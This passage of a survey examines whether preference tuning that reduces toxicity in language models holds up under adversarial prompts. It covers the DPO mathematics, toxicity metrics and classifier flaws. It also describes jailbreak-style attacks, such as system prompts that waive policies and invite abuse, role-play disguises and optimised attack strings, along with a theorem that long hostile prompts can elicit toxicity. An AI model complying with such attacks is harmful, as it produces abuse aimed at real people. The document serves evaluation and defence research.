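# Preference tuning against toxicity in language models: does the reduction carry over from ordinary to adversarial prompts?

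## Toxicity in language models and how preference tuning reduces it

In research on language models, toxicity means rude, disrespectful, hateful or threatening language in a model's output. Models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web, and pick up the abuse in it. One common remedy is preference tuning. Developers mark the less toxic of two replies to the same prompt as preferred, then train the model further on many such pairs until it favours less toxic replies. On ordinary prompts, tuned models produce far less toxic text than untuned ones. It is harder to say how much of that reduction remains when a prompt is provocative, when a user demands abuse, or when an attacker has searched for a prompt that produces it. The answer depends on what the training changes and on how researchers count toxic replies.

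### How a harmless opening leads to abuse

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To generate text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, says that "a base model does not answer you". Given a question, such a model may continue with more questions, as a web page might. This section uses "base model" more broadly, for any model before the preference tuning under study, whatever training it had already received. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following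 instructions helpfully and safely. The first objective does not penalise an insult where a web page would plausibly have contained one.

A small share of web pages contain toxic text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined the training text of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. They scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. By that measure, 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents were toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had been shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined. The researchers also generated text from five models, giving each only a start-of-text marker as input. For every model, the highest toxicity score in a batch of 100 outputs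 averaged more than 0.5.

That is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the training text as the cause. To test this in a controlled experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25% of the training text. The more 4chan text they included, the more toxic the pretrained model's output became. Many developers filter such text out, but this can have drawbacks. In the same experiment, copies that had seen some 4chan text ended up less toxic than the clean copy once the researchers steered their internal activations away from toxicity during generation. Filtering also removes some of a model's ability to recognise toxic text, so later training has to do part of the work of reducing toxicity in any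 case.

A harmless prompt does little to prevent toxic output, because the model has learned what tends to follow it. Some harmless text, such as "full of" or an opening quotation mark, often precedes a swearword or a quoted insult on the web. Once the model generates a toxic token, that token becomes part of the text it continues. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompt. An early insult therefore probably makes further ones more likely.

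### What the word covers

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of a conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes toxicity, which includes rudeness of any kind, from the narrower category of hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics. It also documents faults in Perspective's classifier, such as high scores for harmless sentences that merely name a minority identity.

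Toxicity concerns how language treats people, so polite instructions for building a weapon are not toxic, and neither is a politely worded falsehood. Risk taxonomies make similar distinctions. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) groups toxic language with stereotyping in one broad area, but as a distinct risk, and places misinformation and information hazards elsewhere. *The AI risk repository* (2024) started from a related scheme that has a separate category for malicious use.

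These distinctions matter in practice because training can change one property without changing another. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on a general preference dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% on average and accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, while toxicity barely changed. Results about dangerous instructions don't necessarily apply to toxicity either. Earlier research had found that safety training in English gave limited protection against malicious requests in other languages, but Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that English-only training reduced toxic continuations across 17 languages.

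### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Most studies of toxic output use the prompts that Gehman and colleagues published, or prompts derived from them. The team took sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of toxicity score, which makes toxic sentences far more common in the set than on the web. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long, as a prompt for the model under test to continue.

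Scoring the halves separately after the cut gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. Half of the 100,000 original sentences scored as toxic, but fewer than 22,000 of the first halves did, so more than 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the beginnings of sentences that later became toxic. These prompts contain no toxic language themselves, but a model that has learned web text well may still continue them with toxic text.

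The team sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times as large, did so for 50% and 87%, so greater size alone evidently did not reduce toxicity.

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five untuned models gave at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. The researchers flagged these prompts as a challenge subset, though later studies put its size at 1,199 prompts. Many of the prompts are toxic themselves, while others look innocuous and end in an opening quotation mark or in the middle of a stock phrase.

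Gehman and colleagues also tested existing methods of reducing toxicity on GPT-2. Banning a list of bad words lowered the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation only from 48% to 43%. Further pretraining on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%, a reduction of about half. On toxic prompts, however, the same pretraining lowered the share from 88% to 59%, a reduction of a third.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

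Preference tuning came into wide use through a pipeline that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied to GPT-3. The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Human labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of them their own and the rest from users of OpenAI's service, and the model learned to imitate those answers. SFT teaches a model that predicts web text to answer prompts, but it does not show the model any replies to avoid.

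Comparisons supply that. The labellers ranked several of the model's own outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and any ranking breaks down into preference pairs. From these the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to choices: the probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is

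$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward that is higher by 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible.

In the last step the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely. The objective has a brake:

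$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term measures how far the tuned model $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from the model before this step, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this drift. Without this term, the model could end up giving only a few replies that happen to score well, or producing text on which the reward model's scores mean little. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, the resulting models gave about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The gain is modest, but the labellers were judging many things besides toxicity.

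### Direct preference optimization

PPO needs a separate reward model and a stream of fresh samples, and it is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

In words, the best model takes the old probability of each reply and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it in practice. The trick is to solve the equation for the reward:

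$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left depends on the language model's own probabilities alone. With $d(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio of a reply, the DPO loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad d(y) = \log\big[\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

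- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") reply and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ under the model in training, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$; $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the base model.
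- $d(y)$, the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities, shows how much likelier a reply has become since training began. It is zero at the start, and negative for a reply that has become rarer.
- $\beta$ is the same constant as before. A higher value holds the model closer to the frozen copy.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

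With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), the loss on a single pair starts at $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.693$ because both log-ratios are 0. If training moves the log-ratio to +2 for the preferred reply and −8 for the toxic one, the preferred reply becomes about 7 times as likely as it was, and the toxic one about 3,000 times less likely. The margin is then $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-8) = 1.0$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(1.0) \approx 0.313$.

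A 3,000-fold drop in the probability of a toxic reply can come from small changes to each token. The log-ratios of a reply's tokens add up, so a total of −8 over 20 tokens averages −0.4 per token, which means each token need only become about a third less likely than before. These small changes are enough to make a particular toxic sentence very rare, but the model can still write it.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −3 and −13 would give the same 0.313, even though the preferred reply would also have become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in the update is $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which falls as the gap grows, from 0.5 at the start to about 0.27 in the example. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore have the most weight in training. The average covers only the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so any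 reduction in toxicity on kinds of prompt that the dataset lacks has to come from generalisation.

Researchers usually generate the preference pairs for toxicity themselves. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used Wikipedia sentences as prompts. The preferred reply was an ordinary GPT-2 continuation, and the rejected one came from the same model, steered towards toxic language with a small classifier. They made 24,576 pairs, but training stopped improving after about 6,000. Tuning reduced the toxicity score on the challenge subset from 0.453 to 0.208. For example, GPT-2's most likely next token after "So I'm starting to think she's full of" was a swearword before tuning. After tuning, the most likely token was "it", and the swearword ranked third.

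Other papers build preference pairs differently. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) pairs a toxic sentence with a cleaned-up rewrite of it. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) uses classifier scores, requiring the preferred reply to score no more than 0.5 and the rejected reply to score more than 0.3 higher.

Preference tuning lowers toxicity to the extent that the preferences are about toxicity, so a clear gap in toxicity between the preferred and rejected replies seems to matter a good deal. In the general dataset that Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used, 5.7% of the preferred replies were toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT on the preferred replies slightly raised toxicity, and DPO or PPO then lowered it again, leaving almost no net change.

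DPO is still a standard part of training. *WildTrace* (2026) describes current recipes as SFT, then DPO, plus reinforcement learning, now often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs less compute.

### Counting toxic replies

A model samples its words at random, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and toxic continuations. Researchers therefore sample several continuations per prompt and summarise their toxicity scores in one of three ways. Average toxicity is the mean score over all continuations. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.80, the prompt's average is 0.08, its maximum is 0.80, and it counts in full towards toxicity probability.

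How large a reduction appears depends on the measure. In their multilingual study, Li and colleagues reported all three measures for the same models before and after DPO, using prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. The percentage reductions here are calculated from their figures.

| Measure | mGPT before → after | Reduction | Llama 3 (8B) before → after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | 0.121 → 0.028 | 77% | 0.184 → 0.063 | 66% |
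| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.502 → 0.157 | 69% | 0.613 → 0.298 | 51% |
| Toxicity probability | 46.8% → 3.9% | 92% | 64.2% → 20.1% | 69% |

The number of samples matters even more. If each continuation has a chance $p$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in $k$ samples is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 0.3%, that chance is 1.5% for 5 samples and about 7% for 25.

Measuring toxicity over many samples can also hide how well a reduction carries over. Suppose tuning cuts the chance that a single continuation is toxic by three quarters on every kind of prompt. On mild prompts, that chance falls from 2% to 0.5%, and toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples, falls from 40% to 12%, a reduction of 70%. On provocative prompts, the chance for a single continuation falls from 20% to 5%, but toxicity probability falls only from nearly 100%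 to 72%, a reduction of 27%. The second reduction is smaller, even though tuning worked equally well on both kinds of prompt, because toxicity probability on provocative prompts was so close to its maximum before tuning.

Studies differ in how many samples they draw per prompt and at what temperature. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 samples per prompt, as did the multilingual study, at a temperature of 0.9. The HELM benchmark, a public comparison of language models, draws 5, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023). Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also drew 5, at a temperature of 0.5. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely tokens, so rare toxic continuations seldom appear. But if the toxic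 token is itself the most likely, a low temperature makes it even more likely.

Settings can vary even within one table. Gehman and colleagues drew 10 samples for one compute-intensive detoxification method and 25 for the others, which makes the compute-intensive method look better than it would with 25.

Toxicity figures can differ between papers even when the settings match. Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 50% for the largest GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 31% for the largest GPT-3, again with 25 samples per prompt. It used a random 1,200 of the prompts, which should make little difference. The gap more likely comes from the classifier, which Jigsaw had retrained in the meantime. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old continuations with a newer version and got lower toxicity. Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.3%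 for GPT-4 on the same non-toxic prompts should therefore be compared with their own 31%, not with the 50% from three years before.

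## Ordinary prompts, adversarial prompts and the meaning of transfer

GPT-4 had a toxicity probability of 0.3% on non-toxic openings when nothing in the prompt tried to provoke it. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction that encouraged rude and disrespectful language, the probability for the same openings rose to 100%. Whether the reduction failed in this case depends on whether the instruction counts as adversarial and on how an untuned model would have responded to it.

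### Grades of prompt

Inputs differ in how much effort somebody has put into obtaining toxic text.

| Kind of input | What marks it out | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | Contains no toxic language and does not seek any | "The museum opens at ten, and visitors can" |
| Provocative text | Tends to draw a toxic continuation, though nobody designed it as an attack | "He threw down his cards and shouted, “" |
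| Provocative text in another language | The same, outside the language of the preference pairs | "Il jeta ses cartes et cria : «" |
| Instruction to be toxic | Asks openly for rude language | "Write a rude reply to my brother's joke." |
| Disguised request or stock attack template | Wraps the request in a role, a game or another task, often in wording that people pass around | "You are a pirate with dreadful manners. Review my soup." |
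| Optimised attack | Software searched for the wording, using a particular model as the target | A question about soup, followed by words with no apparent meaning |

Prompts in the last three rows are adversarial when the person using them wants output that the developers tuned the model to avoid. The order of the rows doesn't reliably predict how much a prompt raises toxicity. Wang and colleagues found that plain instructions raised it more, on average, than role-play did. The language row also overlaps with the others, since anyone can translate an instruction or a template.

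A disguised request has the same aim as the original but different wording. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) formalises this by splitting a prompt into a concept, the information it concerns, and a query, the wording that asks the model to expand on that information. In this framework, an attacker may change only the query.

Published labels don't match these rows exactly. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by form: text added before a request, text added after it, altered words, and "jailbreaking", which tells the model to drop its rules. A person or a search program could have written any of these. For toxicity, they use Wang and colleagues' test. Its "adversarial" condition is a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) that encourages toxic language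 and waives the usual policies, which is much closer to an open request than to an optimised attack.

Changing the model itself is different from giving it an adversarial prompt. Someone with a copy of the weights can train the model further on abusive text or alter its internal activations while it runs. But retraining a model until it is abusive doesn't show how the original would have answered a hostile user. An optimised attack found by a search that uses the weights is still a prompt, because the search produces only text and leaves the weights unchanged.

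### Relative reduction and the four measurements

Let $T$ be a model's toxicity on a set of prompts, by any fixed measure. The relative reduction is the share of the base model's toxicity that tuning removes:

$$R = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}}}$$

Transfer is the extent to which the $R$ found on one kind of prompt also appears on another. Testing it requires four toxicity measurements, one before and one after tuning for both ordinary and adversarial prompts. The three invented models below have the same result on ordinary prompts.

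| Model | Ordinary, before → after | $R$ | Adversarial, before → after | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% → 1% | 75% | 80% → 20% | 75% |
| Y | 4% → 1% | 75% | 80% → 60% | 25% |
| Z | 4% → 1% | 75% | 20% → 15% | 25% |

In absolute terms, tuning seems to have helped model Y more on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones, because the rate of toxic replies fell by 20 percentage points instead of 3. In relative terms, it removed three quarters of the toxicity on ordinary prompts but only one quarter on adversarial prompts. Model X shows full transfer but still gives a toxic reply to one adversarial prompt in five. Model Z would rank first if only the tuned models were compared on adversarial prompts, but tuning did little for it there because its base model already gave few toxic replies to them.

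Someone choosing a model to deploy should care most about how much toxicity remains after training. The relative reduction shows whether the training carried over to adversarial prompts.

Wang and colleagues did not run the untuned GPT-3 models with the toxic instruction, so their test lacks one of the four measurements. Even their comparison on ordinary prompts is between different models, because GPT-3 is not GPT-4's base model. GPT-4's toxicity probability with the toxic instruction was 100%, so no untuned model could have scored higher, and this measure cannot show a reduction. The proportion of continuations that were toxic could still have fallen, because toxicity probability may barely change when it is so close to its maximum.

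Alami and colleagues measured all four combinations by testing Falcon 11B, an open model already trained to follow instructions, before and after preference tuning, with and without the encouragement to be toxic. With the encouragement, average toxicity on non-toxic openings was 0.29 before tuning and at most 0.07 after tuning with the two best methods, a relative reduction of at least 76%. Starting from an instruction-following model matters because a base model, which merely continues text, may ignore a request for insults. Its toxicity before tuning would then be low even if it had no tendency to avoid toxic text.

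Small counts make relative reductions erratic. If a base model gives 10 toxic replies to 1,000 prompts and the tuned model gives 3, the reduction is 70%. Two more toxic replies from the tuned model would make it 50%.

### When compliance is a failure

A good reply may contain words that a classifier scores as toxic even when nobody has attacked the model. This can happen when a novelist asks for a villain's lines, a teacher quotes a slur and asks why it offends people, or a company sets up the model behind its comedy app to swear.

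The teacher's prompt is not strictly ordinary, because it contains toxic language, but it does not ask for abuse. A reply that repeats the slur while explaining its history mentions the word without using it against anyone. If a test counts that reply as toxic, the scoring is wrong.

The comedy app raises the question of whose preferences the tuning should serve. Su and colleagues point out that what counts as harmful depends on how people use a model. Profanity aimed at nobody is also different from abuse, though a toxicity score can fail to distinguish them. In Wang and colleagues' test, the three system prompts that raised toxicity most all explicitly told the model to add swearwords, so some of the toxicity they recorded may have come from the model following a style instruction. A model that swears only when an operator wants it to has not obviously lost anything it gained from detoxification.

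The villain is a harder case, because a user can disguise a real insult as fiction. An invented duke can insult an invented servant without harming anyone, but if the servant has the name and habits of the user's neighbour, the user can cut out the speech and send it to the neighbour. This is awkward for Su and colleagues' framework, which assumes that the concept alone determines the set of possible replies and that each reply is either harmful or not. That is plausible for dangerous instructions, which work just as well inside a story. It is less plausible for insults, because their harm depends on whom they address, which can change with how the request is framed.

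A workable rule is to count compliance as a failure when the reply would abuse a real person or group and the developers meant the model to decline. The second condition is easy to overlook, but it matters when preference pairs come only from ordinary prompts, because those pairs contain no example of declining a request for abuse. If a model tuned on them obeys an instruction to be rude, the reduction in toxicity has not transferred, but the developers may never have tried to cover that case.

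### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a tuned model gives a toxic reply to one prompt in a million and a civil reply to all the others. Its average toxicity is negligible, and a test with a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss the exception. But a user who finds that prompt can get a toxic reply every time they enter it, and can post the prompt online.

A low average toxicity score offers a limited guarantee. If scores average 0.01 over a set of prompts, at most 2% of the prompts can score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.01. This limits how common high-scoring prompts are among prompts drawn in the same way, but not among prompts an attacker chooses.

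Both Wang and colleagues and Alami and colleagues describe expected maximum toxicity as a worst-case measure. It accounts for unlucky samples but not for prompts chosen to elicit toxicity. The true worst case is the highest toxicity over all possible prompts, which nobody can measure. A successful attack gives a lower bound on it, but a failed attack proves little because a better search might have succeeded.

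### The argument from mixtures

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the worst case by proof instead of search. Their argument covers any unwanted behaviour, including toxicity.

1. The model's probabilities for whole texts form a mixture, $\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$, of a toxic component $\mathbb{P}_-$ and a civil component $\mathbb{P}_+$. One can picture them as the hostile and civil sources in the training text. The toxic weight $\alpha$ may be tiny, but it is above zero.
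2. The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from $\mathbb{P}_-$, each new sentence is likelier under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$. The logarithm of that ratio averages more than some fixed $\beta > 0$, however long the text already is.
3. The toxic component stays toxic after every prompt. On a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), its average behaviour score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$.

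A prompt $s$ then works as evidence about which component the text comes from. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the toxic component after the prompt is

$$w(s) = \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.001$ and each sentence of the prompt is three times as likely under the toxic component as under the other one. Seven sentences then multiply the odds of the toxic component by $3^7 = 2{,}187$, and its weight rises to $2.187/(2.187 + 0.999)$, or about 69%. After ten sentences its weight is 98%.

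Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any $\epsilon > 0$ one chooses. In the example $\beta$ is about $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives about ten sentences. The weight enters only through its logarithm, so making toxic behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by just six or seven sentences. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, draws the practical conclusion that training which only weakens a behaviour cannot guarantee safety against adversarial prompts.

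The same arithmetic shows how transfer could weaken. Suppose tuning cuts the toxic component's weight from 0.001 to 0.000001 and changes nothing else. Suppose also that the toxic component always gives toxic replies and the civil one never does.

| Hostile sentences in the prompt | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
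| 10 | 98% | 5.6% | 94% |
| 14 | almost 100% | 83% | 17% |

Tuning may also change $\beta$. In experiments with Meta's Llama 2 models, Wolf and colleagues estimated a $\beta$ about five times as high for the tuned chat model as for the pretrained one. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to elicit. If tuning in the example also raised the factor per sentence from 3 to 9, seven hostile sentences would produce 83% toxicity, against 69% before tuning, so the relative reduction would be negative.

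Civil text counts as evidence in the other direction. Wolf and colleagues show that an opening instruction to behave well lengthens the required adversarial prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length. The model's polite replies earlier in a conversation also lengthen it. Generating $n$ replies and keeping the best one adds only $\log n / \beta$ sentences.

### Objections to the premises

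The first premise is easy to satisfy, because one can write any distribution as a mixture of others. Reweighting alone also leaves toxic text possible, because the exact solution behind DPO multiplies each reply's old probability by a positive number, so any reply that was possible before stays possible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, build a more general argument on this property. But the proof requires a component that stays toxic and distinct, and a small probability for every toxic sentence does not amount to one.

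The third premise is probably too strong. People who post abuse on a forum also write civil answers to civil questions, so a component learned from their posts would not be toxic after every prompt. A weaker premise seems sufficient, since the proof only requires toxic behaviour after the prompt it constructs.

Distinguishability is more likely to fail. Civil writing includes novels, court reports and moderators' notes, all of which quote abuse. After several hostile sentences, the civil component may also assign a high probability to the next one, so each sentence shifts the weights less. Preference pairs that put civil replies after provocative text plausibly make this more likely. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the required prompt length follows a different rule if the gap between the components shrinks as the text grows.

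Their experiments don't settle the matter. Nobody knows how to extract a component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to show an unwanted behaviour and used the copy in place of the component. Prompts in the copy's style made the chat model show the behaviour within about three sentences, much as the theory predicts. But a copy trained to behave differently is bound to be distinguishable, and the experiments tested a personality trait and hostility to immigration, not toxicity in general.

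Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for the mixture picture in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They fitted a similar formula to models' responses as the number of examples in the prompt grew. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning had lowered the initial weight of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still brought them back. However, formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about equally well. In small models they trained from scratch, DPO changed both the components and their weights.

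Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) answer no to the question in their title, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 data whose order carried no information. As the models generated further data points, their predictions drifted on average, whereas an exact Bayesian learner's would not. This counts against the simple version of the example, in which every sentence multiplies the odds by the same factor. The formula for $w(s)$ still holds for any model that is such a mixture, because it follows from the rules of probability.

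Even if every premise holds, the theorem covers only the next sentence from a model with fixed weights and no outside safeguards. The prompt whose existence it guarantees may be hard to find without access to the toxic component, or too long for a service that limits input. A filter might also catch the prompt, but in Dutt and colleagues' tests on several models, mainly with requests for dangerous help, stronger filtering reduced harmful output without ever eliminating it. They identified harm by keywords, so the exact level at which harmful output settled is uncertain.

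Su and colleagues derive a similar impossibility result, but from the number of harmful and safe replies available for a given concept. They too assume that the model can still produce the harmful replies after tuning. Neither proof can establish that preference tuning fails to remove toxicity, because that failure is a premise of both.

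## What a toxicity score measures and what it misses

Testing whether the reduction carries over requires measuring toxicity before and after tuning, on both ordinary and adversarial prompts. Researchers usually get all four measurements from a classifier, and its mistakes don't cancel out when researchers calculate a relative reduction. How much the mistakes distort the result depends on how common toxic replies are, what the replies are about and how openly they insult people, all of which tuning and attacks can change.

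### How the tools produce a score

Perspective API's classifier reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) explains that it combines neighbouring bytes into short blocks and feeds them to a neural network whose last layer returns the score. This helps with misspellings and emoji, which people use to get abuse past filters. The training data consisted of 38 million records, mostly in English, that Jigsaw took from comments sent to the service and had human raters label. According to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, raters for Jigsaw's public datasets used Perspective's definition of toxicity, except that a rude comment needed to be only "somewhat likely" to make them leave a discussion.

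*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes the score as a calibrated probability that a text is toxic, so 0.7 means more certainty than 0.5, not worse abuse. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore outscore a frightening but indirect threat. Hartmann and colleagues call the score uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised it on data in which half the texts were toxic. Both descriptions can be right, because a score that is calibrated on balanced data can overstate the probability of toxicity where toxic texts are rarer. If nine in ten texts that score 0.9 in the balanced data are toxic, the odds are 9 to 1. In a collection where only 1% of texts are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

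Perspective also scores each text without the conversation around it. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025), whose *TuneShield* system aims to keep toxicity out of chatbots during training, point out that a reply of just "yes" can endorse a harmful stereotype. Hartmann and colleagues note that the service processes only the first 501 characters. That is enough for a 20-token continuation, but it would miss abuse that appears later in a chat model's reply.

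Unitary trained Detoxify, an open alternative, on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to the model card for one version, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a comment with swearwords will probably be classified as toxic whatever its tone or intent, even if the writer is joking about themselves.

Llama Guard detects unsafe content, which only partly overlaps with toxicity. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a small Llama 2 model that Meta trained to read a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then generate the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word is the score. The six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. In the team's example of an unsafe reply, a user who wants a tiger is advised to steal one from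 a zoo, which is criminal advice but not rude. An insult such as "talentless fool" would break none of the six rules. Only 1,909 of the 13,997 labelled replies fell under violence and hate, so a drop in Llama Guard's flags may have little to do with toxicity. Users can put other categories in the prompt, including rudeness, but the result then depends on how they word the rule.

A language-model judge works similarly but needs no special training. The researcher gives a general-purpose model a definition of toxicity and a text, and asks for a label or a rating. Cheruvu and colleagues instead ask a safety-tuned model whether continuing a conversation would be safe, without mentioning toxicity, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This method uses the model's training to refuse, so it probably also flags polite requests that the model would decline.

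### False alarms

Some false alarms come from how people label the training data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets. It marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Perspective similarly scored "What's up, bro!" at 7% and an equivalent greeting in African American English at 90%. When the researchers told a new group of raters which dialect a tweet was in, the raters were less likely to think it could offend anyone.

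Welbl and colleagues tested how false alarms affect the measurement of detoxification. They reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training text, filtering its output, steering its activations, and combining these methods. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Average human ratings fell along with average Perspective scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, people found far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the mismatch grew as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false alarms. For the model with the most heavily filtered training text, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

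None of those methods was preference tuning, but the reason for the mismatch applies to any method that works. Imagine a classifier that detects 80% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a share $p$ of replies is truly toxic, the classifier flags the share

$$m = 0.80\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)$$

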